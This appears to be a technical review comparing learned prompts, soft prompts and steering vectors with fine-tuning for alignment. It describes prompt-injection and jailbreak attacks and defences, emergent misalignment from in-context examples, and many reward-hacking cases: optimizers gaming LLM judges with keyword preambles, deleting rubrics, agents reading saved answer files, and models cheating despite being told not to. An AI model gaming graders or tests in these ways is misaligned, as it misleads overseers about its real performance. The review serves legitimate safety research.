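Alignment training, usually the last stage in making a chat model, adjusts the weights so that the model gives helpful answers, refuses dangerous requests and ignores instructions that attackers have planted in the text it reads. Much of it is preference fine-tuning, which uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on these pairs, then uses an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the chat model's weights so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model without a reward model, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

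Researchers have used learned inputs to make frozen models more helpful, better at refusing harmful requests and more resistant to attack. These inputs often work nearly as well as fine-tuning on ordinary requests, but usually do worse when an attacker optimizes against them.

### Rewriting the user's prompt

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO), used a second model to rewrite prompts before passing them to the frozen one. They started from about 14,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to ask for the qualities that made the preferred one better. The team then trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to produce such rewrites. BPO does not change the answering model's weights, so it also works with closed models.

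GPT-4 judged whether the rewritten or original prompts produced better answers on four sets of test questions. BPO's average lead, its win rate minus its loss rate, was 22.0 points for GPT-3.5, 10.1 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. When GPT-3.5 rewrote its own prompts without any preference data, the lead was 4.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the preferences.

The team also compared BPO with preference fine-tuning on Vicuna, an open chat model:

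| Comparison | Lead, Vicuna 7B | Lead, Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO over the original model | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| DPO over the original model | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| BPO over the original model | 18.5 | 13.1 |
| BPO over PPO | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| BPO over DPO | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| BPO and DPO together over DPO alone | 12.8 | 11.2 |

BPO beat PPO and tied with DPO. Adding it to a DPO-trained model helped further, so rewriting the prompt gave a gain that training the weights had not. Part of the gain may come from length, because BPO often asks for explanations and more detail, and automatic judges tend to favour longer answers. When a user asked for a summary, the rewriter tended to make the mistake of rewriting the passage as well as the instruction.

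BPO's rewriter learned to imitate ChatGPT's rewrites, and its training never scored the answers they led to. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, trained the rewriter, which they call a prompter, by reinforcement learning on those answers. Let ρ(x′ | x) be the probability that the prompter turns the user's prompt x into x′, and let ρ₀ be the prompter before training. The objective is to choose ρ to maximize

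E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀)

where the frozen model produces y from the rewritten prompt x′. The reward r still judges y as an answer to the original prompt, which discourages rewrites that change the question. A larger λ keeps the prompter closer to its starting point. The best prompter has a simple form:

ρ*(x′ | x) ∝ ρ₀(x′ | x) · exp(R(x, x′)/λ)

Here R(x, x′) is the average reward of the frozen model's answers to x′. Ideal fine-tuning has the same form, but it reweights answers instead of prompts: π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the frozen model and β is the strength of the KL penalty used in fine-tuning.

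For example, suppose a good answer earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. The frozen model answers well 10% of the time with the original prompt and 30% of the time with a rewrite, and the untrained prompter uses each half the time. With λ = 0.1, the trained prompter picks the rewrite 88% of the time, for an average reward of 0.28. No value of λ can bring the average above 0.30. Fine-tuning the model with β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of a good answer by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the share of good answers to the original prompt from 10% to 86%.

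Trivedi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in average reward between ideal fine-tuning and the best prompter:

gap ≤ r_max · E[TV(π*, π₀)] + r_max · E[TV(π₀(· | x), π₀(· | x′))] − λ · E[KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀)]

TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers, and r_max is the largest possible reward. The bound grows the further fine-tuning would move the model's answers and the more the untrained prompter's rewrites change them. It shrinks as training moves the prompter away from ρ₀. In the example, the bound is 0.76 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.83, and the actual gap is 0.58.

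Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a prompter can match RLHF with a limited KL divergence, one large enough to bring the bound down to zero. In the example, that would take a divergence of 8.6, but a prompter that starts by choosing evenly between two prompts can't reach a divergence above ln 2, or about 0.69. The bound limits how far a prompter can fall behind RLHF, but it doesn't show that the prompter can catch up.

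The Align-Pro experiments paired two small prompters with two frozen models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used 100 questions from each of three datasets. Across the 12 combinations of prompter, frozen model and dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answers to rewritten prompts in 46 to 67% of cases (58% on average) and the answers to the original prompts in 23 to 46% (29% on average). The rest were ties. The rewritten prompts did better in 11 combinations and equally well in the other.

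These win rates are all against the same frozen model with no prompter. The team also fine-tuned the models with RLHF and says Align-Pro's average reward came close to theirs, but it shows this only in a chart and had no judge compare the two directly. It also didn't test an untrained prompter, so some of the gain may come from rewriting the prompts rather than from training the prompter. The baseline may also have received the prompter's instruction by mistake, because one of its published answers opens by offering a refined version of the text for use by another language model, which is what that instruction asks for.

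The best prompt also depends on how the developer uses the answers. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) deals with systems that sample several answers and keep the best or the most common one. Suppose one prompt's answers always score 0.6, while another's score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first prompt is better if the system samples only one answer. If it keeps the best of four, the second is better, with an average of 0.94, and a search that ignored the sampling method would choose the wrong prompt.

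### Shifting refusals

Developers often put a written safety prompt in front of the user's request. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studied how such prompts work by giving eight open models pairs of similar questions, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The models' activations separated harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt, and adding one did not make the separation noticeably clearer. Instead, it shifted the activations for both kinds of question in a direction that made refusal more likely. Llama 2's official safety prompt raised the model's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

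The team's method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), turns the written prompt into a soft prompt and trains it to treat the two kinds of question differently:

1. Run the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with and without written safety prompts, and record the last layer's activation at the final token.
2. Reduce each activation to its four main directions of variation, and fit a linear classifier that predicts how likely the model is to refuse.
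3. Adjust the soft prompt so that this predicted likelihood rises for harmful questions and falls for harmless ones, compared with the written prompt.
4. Penalize changes to the activation in all other directions.

Like a steering vector, this method uses a refusal direction, but the frozen layers have to produce the shift from an input. The table gives averages over the eight models. The first two data columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests from two test sets, and the last shows how often their answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model.

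| Safety prompt | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 9.8% | 10.3% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 5.0% | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 63.5% |

DRO also cut refusals of harmless questions to 2.0%, from 7.1% with the written prompt. Without the penalty in step 4, the win rate on ordinary instructions fell to 52.6%.

Two of the eight models Zheng and colleagues tested, Llama 2 and Code Llama, had already been through extensive safety training and complied with only 1 to 3% of MaliciousInstruct requests without a safety prompt. The other six complied with 30 to 77%, and DRO reduced that to 1 to 3%. This suggests that a learned input can produce about as many refusals as safety training when users make harmful requests plainly. The comparison is rough because it is between different models, and Zheng and colleagues didn't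 fine-tune any of them on preferences to compare with DRO.

*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) trained soft prompts in opposing pairs, one to make the model refuse harmful requests and one to make it comply with them. Training also constrained the refusing prompt not to reject harmless requests.

### One vector for every layer

*Aligner* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a learned input with preference fine-tuning. The method learns a single vector and supplies it to every layer, where the frozen matrices compute a key and a value from it. Each layer attends to this vector separately from the text, scales the result by a learned factor and adds it to the normal attention output. The method trains about 5,000 numbers for a seven-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 4.2 million for LoRA.

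Because Aligner has only one learned vector, that vector always receives all of the separate attention. Each layer therefore adds the same shift at every position, whatever the text. This is closer to constant steering than to a soft prompt, except that the same learned vector determines the shift in every layer.

The team trained Aligner and LoRA with DPO on the same 160,000 safety preferences. GPT-4 rated the two methods about equal overall, with some variation between categories of harm. The paper reports this result only as a chart, but this is the cleanest comparison between the two approaches because the data and the objective were the same.

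On general instruction-following, Aligner with a single vector did slightly worse than LoRA. GPT-4 judged Aligner's answers better on 20 of 80 questions, LoRA's better on 26, and the rest ties. With ten vectors, Aligner did as well as LoRA. On a larger model, LoRA's answers were judged better on 31 questions and the single vector's on 16. In mathematics, Aligner matched other methods only when it trained as many parameters as they did.

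Zhou and colleagues conclude that models handle "form", in which they include values, separately from knowledge and reasoning. The results don't establish a separation that clean, but they fit the idea that safety training mostly elicits responses the model can already produce. A constant shift can make those responses more likely but can store little new knowledge.

### Resisting injected instructions

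In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that a model reads on a user's behalf. Developers want the model to follow the user's instructions and treat the hidden one as data. Learning this behaviour is harder than learning one task, because the defence has to work for any instruction and any document.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained a soft prompt of five vectors to make a frozen model ignore instructions injected into its input. Half of the training examples contained an injected instruction. The target output was always the frozen model's own response to the example without the injection, so that the vectors would not change the model's style. Developers can leave the vectors out when they don't need the protection.

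In the largest test, which used 31,000 simple injections, attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time against the vectors, averaged over four models, and between 0.20% and 0.51% of the time against fine-tuned defences. The vectors had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary answers.

Stronger attacks use the model's gradients to search for text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker in this test knew the learned vectors and could optimize against them. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded. Full fine-tuning used the same loss and data as the vectors. The last column gives results for SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains LoRA updates on preferences.

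| Model | No defence | Five vectors | Full fine-tuning | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than the vectors on all four models, and SecAlign did better on three. The vectors more than halved the attack success rate on the two Llama models, but a defence that fails a quarter to three-quarters of the time won't stop a determined attacker. The weight-based defences were also unreliable on Falcon and Qwen.

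Optimizing a text prompt as the defence worked much less well. An automatic prompt optimizer that used GPT-4o's feedback stopped the simple attacks on Llama 3, but on Qwen it did not reduce their success and cut the win rate on ordinary instructions from 32.7% to 13.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the soft prompt's success to its larger search space. The vectors they learned were about 100 times as large as those of real tokens, so ordinary text is unlikely to have the same effect.

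Chen and colleagues also tried training the vectors with SecAlign's preference objective, which rewards the right answer and penalizes obeying the injection. This blocked every simple attack on Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered the win rate on ordinary instructions from 29.1% to 18.7% with one vector, 26.8% with five and 19.6% with 20. With LoRA, the same objective gave a win rate of 27.5%. They infer that a few vectors are not enough to learn the objective. But 20 vectors did worse than five, which suggests that the training had trouble finding a good solution. Aligner learned from preferences with a single vector, perhaps because its vector acts on every layer directly.

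### Adversarial text from users

DefensiveTokens are designed for cases where the user is honest and the attack is in a document. Chen and colleagues state that the method doesn't apply to jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

Zheng and colleagues tested their safety prompts against a jailbreak that added adversarial text to each harmful request. On average, the models complied with 54.1% of these requests without a safety prompt, 13.3% with the written prompt and 3.1% with the prompt learned by DRO. The test was weak because the attack text was optimized on Llama 2 and reused on the other models, rather than optimized against the learned prompts. The attack rarely worked even on Llama 2, which complied with only 2% of the requests when it had no safety prompt.

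A learned input can backfire. In the same test, ordinary prompt tuning on the same 200 questions raised Llama 2's compliance under attack from 2% to 27%, even though the written prompt it started from had reduced compliance to zero.

In the injection results, five vectors that stopped nearly all simple attacks let through about half of the attacks optimized against them. Jailbreaks are a different problem, but a safety prompt tested only against recycled attacks could be similarly vulnerable to an adaptive attacker.

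### Long conversations

Since longer texts dilute attention to a prompt, an instruction at the start of a long conversation should lose influence. The experiments above provide little evidence of whether this happens in practice, because Cheng and colleagues limited BPO to single-turn requests and the other comparisons were also based on single responses.

The closest evidence is a test that placed the injections in very long prompts for using outside tools. The five defensive vectors cut the injections' average success rate from 26.6% to 5.2%, while full fine-tuning cut it to 0.6%. On short prompts, the vectors had cut it from 74.6% to 1.7%. Their weaker effect on long prompts is consistent with dilution, but those prompts also involved an unfamiliar kind of task, and most of the injections that still succeeded were against Qwen.

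Long conversations should affect these methods differently. A safety prompt or soft prompt at the start of the context gets further from the latest message with every turn. A prompter like BPO or Align-Pro can rewrite each new message, so its additions are always recent. Aligner adds a shift of the same size however long the text is, and fine-tuned weights also act on every token.

Repeating a written instruction near the end of the prompt isn't a reliable remedy. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that restates the user's task after the document. It reduced the success rate of injections from 27% to 11% on one benchmark but only from 75% to 68% on another.

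### Spillover from narrow examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found that bad examples in the context can have the same effect without changing the weights.

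Liu and colleagues tested what causes this. They put sets of eight answers that gave risky financial advice or encouraged dangerous sports into the model's context, presenting each set in two ways. The answers appeared either as demonstrations, each after the question it answered, with a space at the end for the model's next response, or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and another model judged whether its replies were misaligned.

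With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with demonstrations than with documents for finance, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With documents, the rate was less than 1%. Even without the questions related to money, danger, medicine or crime, demonstrations led to misaligned answers about 30% of the time.

Asking the model to continue in the same way mattered more than the layout. A log of the harmful answers produced 3.9% misaligned replies by itself and 52.3% with this request. For documents, the request raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%.

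Grok 4.1 showed less spillover from the context, and several other leading models showed none. A system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence seemed to prevent spillover, since an independent human rater found no misaligned answers in a sample of replies produced with that message. The experiment didn't fine-tune any of these models on the same examples, so it can't show whether fine-tuning or context spreads the behaviour further.

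Liu and colleagues took their harmful answers from existing datasets, and it is unclear whether a prompt optimized for a narrow goal would spill over in the same way. Prompt optimizers often add worked examples and tell the model to follow them, which is the framing that caused the spillover in Gemini. A few bad examples in an optimized prompt could therefore affect the model's behavior on other tasks.

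## Is an optimized input easier to reward-hack than a weight update?

Freezing a model's weights doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly judged another's drafts. Even with the weights fixed, the judge's scores could keep rising while the real quality of the drafts fell. *COBALT* (2026) studies a similar failure in programming, where a wrong test case can lead a model to break a correct program.

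It is less clear whether optimizing an input leads to more hacking than training the weights, or less. The case for less hacking is an argument from reach:

1. A learned input can get fewer behaviours out of a model than a weight update can.
2. The most severe hacks are behaviours the model would hardly ever produce by itself, so an optimizer needs a lot of reach to get to them.
3. Optimizing an input therefore leads to less severe hacking.

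The case for more hacking is an argument from unfamiliar inputs:

1. An optimized input can be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may respond to it in strange ways.
2. Scorers are least reliable on strange outputs.
3. An optimizer looks for high scores, and the scorer's errors are often the cheapest way to get them.
4. Optimizing an input therefore leads to more hacking.

The experiments with small transformers support the first step of the argument from reach, since a prefix failed at a task that a LoRA update with the same number of parameters learned. The claim about severe hacks is more doubtful. Chat models already hedge, write at length and guess confidently, so if a grader rewards any of these habits, an optimizer may be able to exploit the grader by adding one sentence to the input.

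The argument from unfamiliar inputs fits soft prompts better than text. The vectors that defended models against prompt injection were about 100 times as large as those of real tokens, whereas GEPA's prompts are ordinary English. The argument also depends on strange inputs producing strange outputs, because the scorer grades only the outputs. But the defensive vectors had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary answers.

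Scorers become unreliable when outputs change. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites evidence that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data. Weight training can also cause this problem. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed reward model earned higher rewards while its videos lost motion and image quality.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

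Overoptimization is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from a frozen model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the true reward either rises throughout as n grows, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold, because beyond it a higher score comes with worse answers.

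Wahi constructed a small numerical example that shows this pattern. A model has five possible outputs, and two flawed scorers grade them:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Rare-error scorer | Common-error scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

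The rare-error scorer is roughly right about a, b and c but overrates d and e, which the model seldom produces. With one sample, the average score is 0.30 and the average true reward is 0.31. Keeping the best of eight raises the score to 0.78 and the true reward to its peak of 0.68. With 100 samples, the program almost always finds a d or an e to keep, so the score reaches 0.95 but the true reward falls to 0.29, which is worse than not selecting at all.

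A flawed score doesn't always lead to reward hacking. If a scorer added 0.2 to the true reward of every answer, the ranking wouldn't change, so picking the highest-scoring answer would do no harm. The risk depends on which outputs the scorer overrates and whether the optimizer can make them more common.

### What a limit on change guarantees

Wahi's framework measures a scorer's overall error by the gap g(π), the average score of policy π minus its average true reward. Optimization can widen this gap only so far if the policy stays close to the original π₀:

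|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M · √(d/2)

Here d is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, averaged over questions, and M is the width of the range of the scorer's errors. For example, if the scorer is never more than 0.1 too low or 0.9 too high, M is 1. The bound follows from two standard facts: changing the policy can change the average error by at most M times the total variation distance between the two policies, and that distance is at most √(d/2).

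With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows at most 0.1 of added error. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the gap can never change by more than 1. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the bound on its added error is 0.56 with 4 samples and 0.96 with 16.

The bound applies equally to prompts, soft prompts and weights. A short instruction can move a model far from its original behaviour, so the bound doesn't support the argument from reach. Another of Wahi's examples shows that a method with a lower bound doesn't necessarily hack less.

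Suppose a model picks among three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the scorer gives the second one a 1 and the others 0. Method A can either leave the probabilities alone or change them to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Method B can either leave them alone or change them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267. A's change is about 20 times as large as B's, with a divergence of 0.280 compared with 0.013. But A's change makes the overrated output less likely, so the largest gap A can produce between expected score and true value is the original 0.333. B's change makes that output more likely and raises the gap to 0.4.

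Both methods stay within the bound. The bound allows B's change to add up to 0.082 to the gap, and it adds 0.067. The bound would allow A's change to add up to 0.374, but A cannot move in the harmful direction.

Wahi proves that if method B can produce every policy that method A can, B's largest possible gap is at least as large as A's, because A's worst policy is also available to B. This part of the argument from reach is sound, but to use it, a developer would have to show that a particular kind of weight update can reproduce everything a particular kind of optimized input can do. That isn't obvious, since one fixed prompt acts as a different weight change for each input.

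Even then, the result compares the worst policies available, and an optimizer may not find those. A prompt search could find an exploit that weight training misses, just as GEPA outscored GRPO on most of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks.

### Why limited reach helps with some errors and not others

Wahi used the five-output model to compare three ways of optimizing a score. A flexible optimizer can set the five probabilities freely, subject to a KL penalty that weakens as optimization pressure increases. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 samples. A bounded method, which stands in for prompt optimization, can adjust only one number, t, between −2 and 2. It multiplies the probability of each output by e^(tf), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e, and rescales the results to sum to one. A positive t favours the rarer outputs, and a negative t favours a.

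The table shows where each method ends up at its strongest setting.

| Method | Rare-error scorer: score | True reward | Common-error scorer: score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Flexible optimizer | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Bounded method | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The bounded method does best with the rare-error scorer, because it can't put all its probability on the overrated output *e*. But it does even worse than the flexible optimizer with the common-error scorer, because the overrated output is now *a*. The model already produces *a* half the time, so a small adjustment makes it nearly certain.

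The bounded method's good result with the rare-error scorer also depends on limiting t to 2, which is already slightly past the point where true reward peaks. If t could go up to 4, the true reward would fall to 0.40, the same as the flexible optimizer's.

Wahi chose these numbers for illustration and does not suggest that real prompts follow this formula. The example shows that a developer who relies on limited reach needs to know where the scorer's errors are. Limited reach can help when the scorer overrates something unusual, but it won't help much when the scorer overrates long answers or familiar phrases, which models produce all the time.

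### Finding loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compares reinforcement learning with three methods that don't change the weights. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated regulatory settings. Of these, 32 use real regulations, such as rules on insider trading and bankruptcy, without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes into fictional worlds.

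In each setting, Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the rules, its role and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan. It isn't instructed to look for loopholes. Gemini 3 Flash translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their consequences and calculates the score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the program writes a rule that closes it and adds that rule to the next round's instructions.

Reinforcement learning ran for ten rounds of six plans, with a LoRA update after each round. The other methods also got 60 plans per setting:

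- Best-of-n sampling wrote all its plans in one pass, without seeing any new rules.
- Iterative prompting showed the frozen model the growing list of rules in each round.
- EvoPrompt combined and altered earlier plans and kept those that scored highest.

The main measure is recall, the share of known loopholes that a method found. Precision is the share of a method's plans that matched a known loophole. Gemini 3 Flash labeled whether each plan matched a loophole, and its labels agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

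| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical settings, but EvoPrompt did slightly better on the synthetic settings, and both EvoPrompt and plain sampling did clearly better on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these settings is built around a planted loophole, so a method gains less from searching further once it has found it. Real regulations have several loopholes, and an optimizer has to keep adapting as new rules close them.

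The result is limited evidence about prompt optimization because none of the methods searched for a reusable prompt that would make the model better at earning points, as GEPA would have done. EvoPrompt was designed to evolve prompts, but here it evolved the plans themselves. Iterative prompting changed the instructions, but only by adding rules against loopholes the model had already found. The experiment therefore shows that training the weights can beat searching over outputs, but not that weights can encode exploits that a prompt can't.

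What the model learned through weight updates carried over to new settings. The best version of the model trained on the historical settings found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in the synthetic and fictional settings than models trained directly on those settings. An exploit written into a prompt might also carry over, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

The most striking reported figure, a 25-fold gap between reinforcement learning and iterative prompting, comes from a single setting about social-media engagement. Iterative prompting reached a top score of 720 in that setting, which puts reinforcement learning at about 18,000. The scoring criteria give one point per 1,000 views, with no upper limit, and 20 points for reaching the intended audience, and deduct 100 for a suspended account. A plan that the simulator credits with millions of views can therefore score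 many times higher than every other plan.

Points mean something different in each setting, so ratios of scores can't be averaged into a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning hacks. In an airline-ticket setting, a traveller earns one point per dollar saved and 50 for arriving. In longer training runs, the best scores ranged from 328 in a credit-card setting to 72,000 in a government procurement setting. Reinforcement learning found 1.4 times as many loopholes as iterative prompting, measured by recall on all the historical settings.

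### Prompts that exploit their graders

Prompt optimizers have exploited graders in commercial use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automatic prompt optimization for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. In one compliance task, an agent had to find defective clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A language model judged whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's.

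The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation included a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each test only once. Such a large jump is still unlikely to be due to chance, because repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case.

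Two other incidents involved errors outside the judge's own judgment:

- An optimizer replaced the entire rubric of a code-rating prompt with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained any ratings, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge had been, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program selected the broken prompt as the best one.
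- A data error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, and the optimizer removed the tax rules from its prompt to make it agree with the label.

In these cases, the frozen model used certain words, gave unstructured answers or stopped checking for a problem, all of which a prompt can easily cause. The incidents are strong evidence that small changes to a prompt can exploit a scorer. But Wahi didn't train weights on the same tasks, so the incidents can't show which method is more prone to reward hacking.

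*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) measured how often prompt optimizers exploit their evaluation criteria. It used 148 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each prompt at least once in 20 attempts. The optimizer could rewrite the prompt, but the program still checked the output against the original instructions.

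TextGrad, an earlier optimizer that uses a language model's criticism to revise prompts, changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" in one prompt and banned particular words in others. Such changes make the answer more likely to pass, but they add constraints the user didn't ask for. They are milder than the keyword trick because an answer with 65 sentences still does what the user asked.

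GPT-4.1 labelled 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts as hacks, compared with 37.2% of those from PrefPO, the team's own optimizer. PrefPO has a language model compare two outputs without seeing their prompts, then revises the prompt that produced the worse output. Similar shares of the two optimizers' prompts passed every check in all 20 test runs, 84.5% for TextGrad and 82.4% for PrefPO.

These hacking rates are rough because no human checked GPT-4.1's labels, and it also labelled 12.8% of the original prompts as hacks, even though those prompts define the task. The difference between the two optimizers is still large enough to matter. Both edit text for the same frozen model, so an optimizer's search method can greatly affect hacking even when the kind of input stays the same.

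Weight training can produce the same mismatch between score and performance. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy to only 1.1 times. In Wahi's compliance task, the pass rate rose to about 3.5 times its starting value with no improvement in detection. The tasks and graders are too different for a direct comparison.

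### The missing comparison

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* comes closest to a controlled test. It compares GEPA with reinforcement learning on three deliberately exploitable rewards. One favours following a hint to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test. Another favours agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users but not those of sceptical ones. In the third task, the model builds a chain of words and then criticizes it, and the grader is more likely to accept the chain if the model doesn't mention the chain's flaws.

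Both methods produced models that hacked frequently. On two of the three tasks, though, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This gives some support to the argument from reach, but part of the difference came from the search. When the researchers showed GEPA examples of answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning, it found better prompts. Some of the missing reward had therefore been within a prompt's reach all along. (The prompts usually described the hack in plain English, which makes it easier to catch.)

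This experiment used text prompts, so it doesn't test the argument from unfamiliar inputs. Testing it would require training a soft prompt and a weight update on the same flawed reward and measuring true quality separately. No such study seems to exist.

Xu and colleagues compared tuning soft prompts with tuning full weights on mathematics problems, but their reward for correct final answers leaves relatively little room for hacking. Repeating the comparison with a reward that also favoured a feature such as confident wording would provide most of the missing evidence on whether optimized inputs are easier to reward-hack.

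An experiment would need to compare the two methods at equal scores as well as after equal amounts of training. In the original experiment, soft prompts improved accuracy much less than weight training did. A method that learns less overall will also learn fewer hacks, but that doesn't make it safer for a developer who needs a certain level of performance.

A further test could distinguish the hacks a soft prompt can produce from the hacks that reinforcement learning on the prompt finds. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trains a soft prompt to imitate a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. The method collects the trained model's responses, keeps those that pass an automatic check, and adjusts the prompt vectors to make the original frozen model more likely to give the same responses. If the trained model had learned to exploit the check, its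 hacks would pass and stay in the training data. If the soft prompt learned to reproduce them, that would show that a soft prompt can produce these hacks, even if reinforcement learning on the prompt alone had never found them.

### Defences that work for both

A more accurate score helps whether the optimizer changes weights or text, but accuracy is hard to improve. Wahi rewrote the rubric of a code-rating judge four times without any lasting gain in its agreement with reference ratings. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with no other change, raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings supplied the other reference ratings. A judge with higher average accuracy can still have a rare error that an optimizer finds and makes common. Using several judges helps only if they make different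 mistakes.

Held-out test cases also work for both methods. If the optimizer never sees them, they show whether a prompt or a model has memorized the training cases. They wouldn't reveal the keyword trick if the same judge graded them, because the preamble would raise the held-out score too. Held-out scores are also less reliable when the test set is small. In Wahi's largest test set, which had 19 cases, the held-out score rose by 10.5 points, close to the 11.1-point rise in the training score. Most of the other test sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the score by 12 to 25 points.

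A planted case that no honest system should pass can expose other kinds of cheating. Wahi discovered this by accident when one of 47 contract cases wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents with file access passed all 47 cases, including the faulty one, because they had found saved copies of the expected answers. Without file access, the same agent scored 68.1%. Removing file access eliminated this exploit, and would do so for a trained model as well as a prompted one.

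Developers can also use a monitor to look for hacking during optimization. In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing responses the monitor flagged reduced hacking more than screening them out of the training data did. But when the monitor was inaccurate, penalties damaged the model's programming ability more, and some models learned to exploit the monitor. A prompt search could use a monitor in either way, and would presumably be just as able to exploit it.

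Inoculation prompting carries over less easily to input optimization. During training, the developer tells the model that hacking is acceptable, so that it learns to hack only when told it may, and then removes the instruction before deployment. This works only if the instruction is separate from whatever is being optimized, which it isn't when a prompt search can rewrite the whole prompt. Even in weight training, inoculation prompting gave only modest protection in the same experiments, and the results varied widely.

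Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which a model hacked a task 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%.

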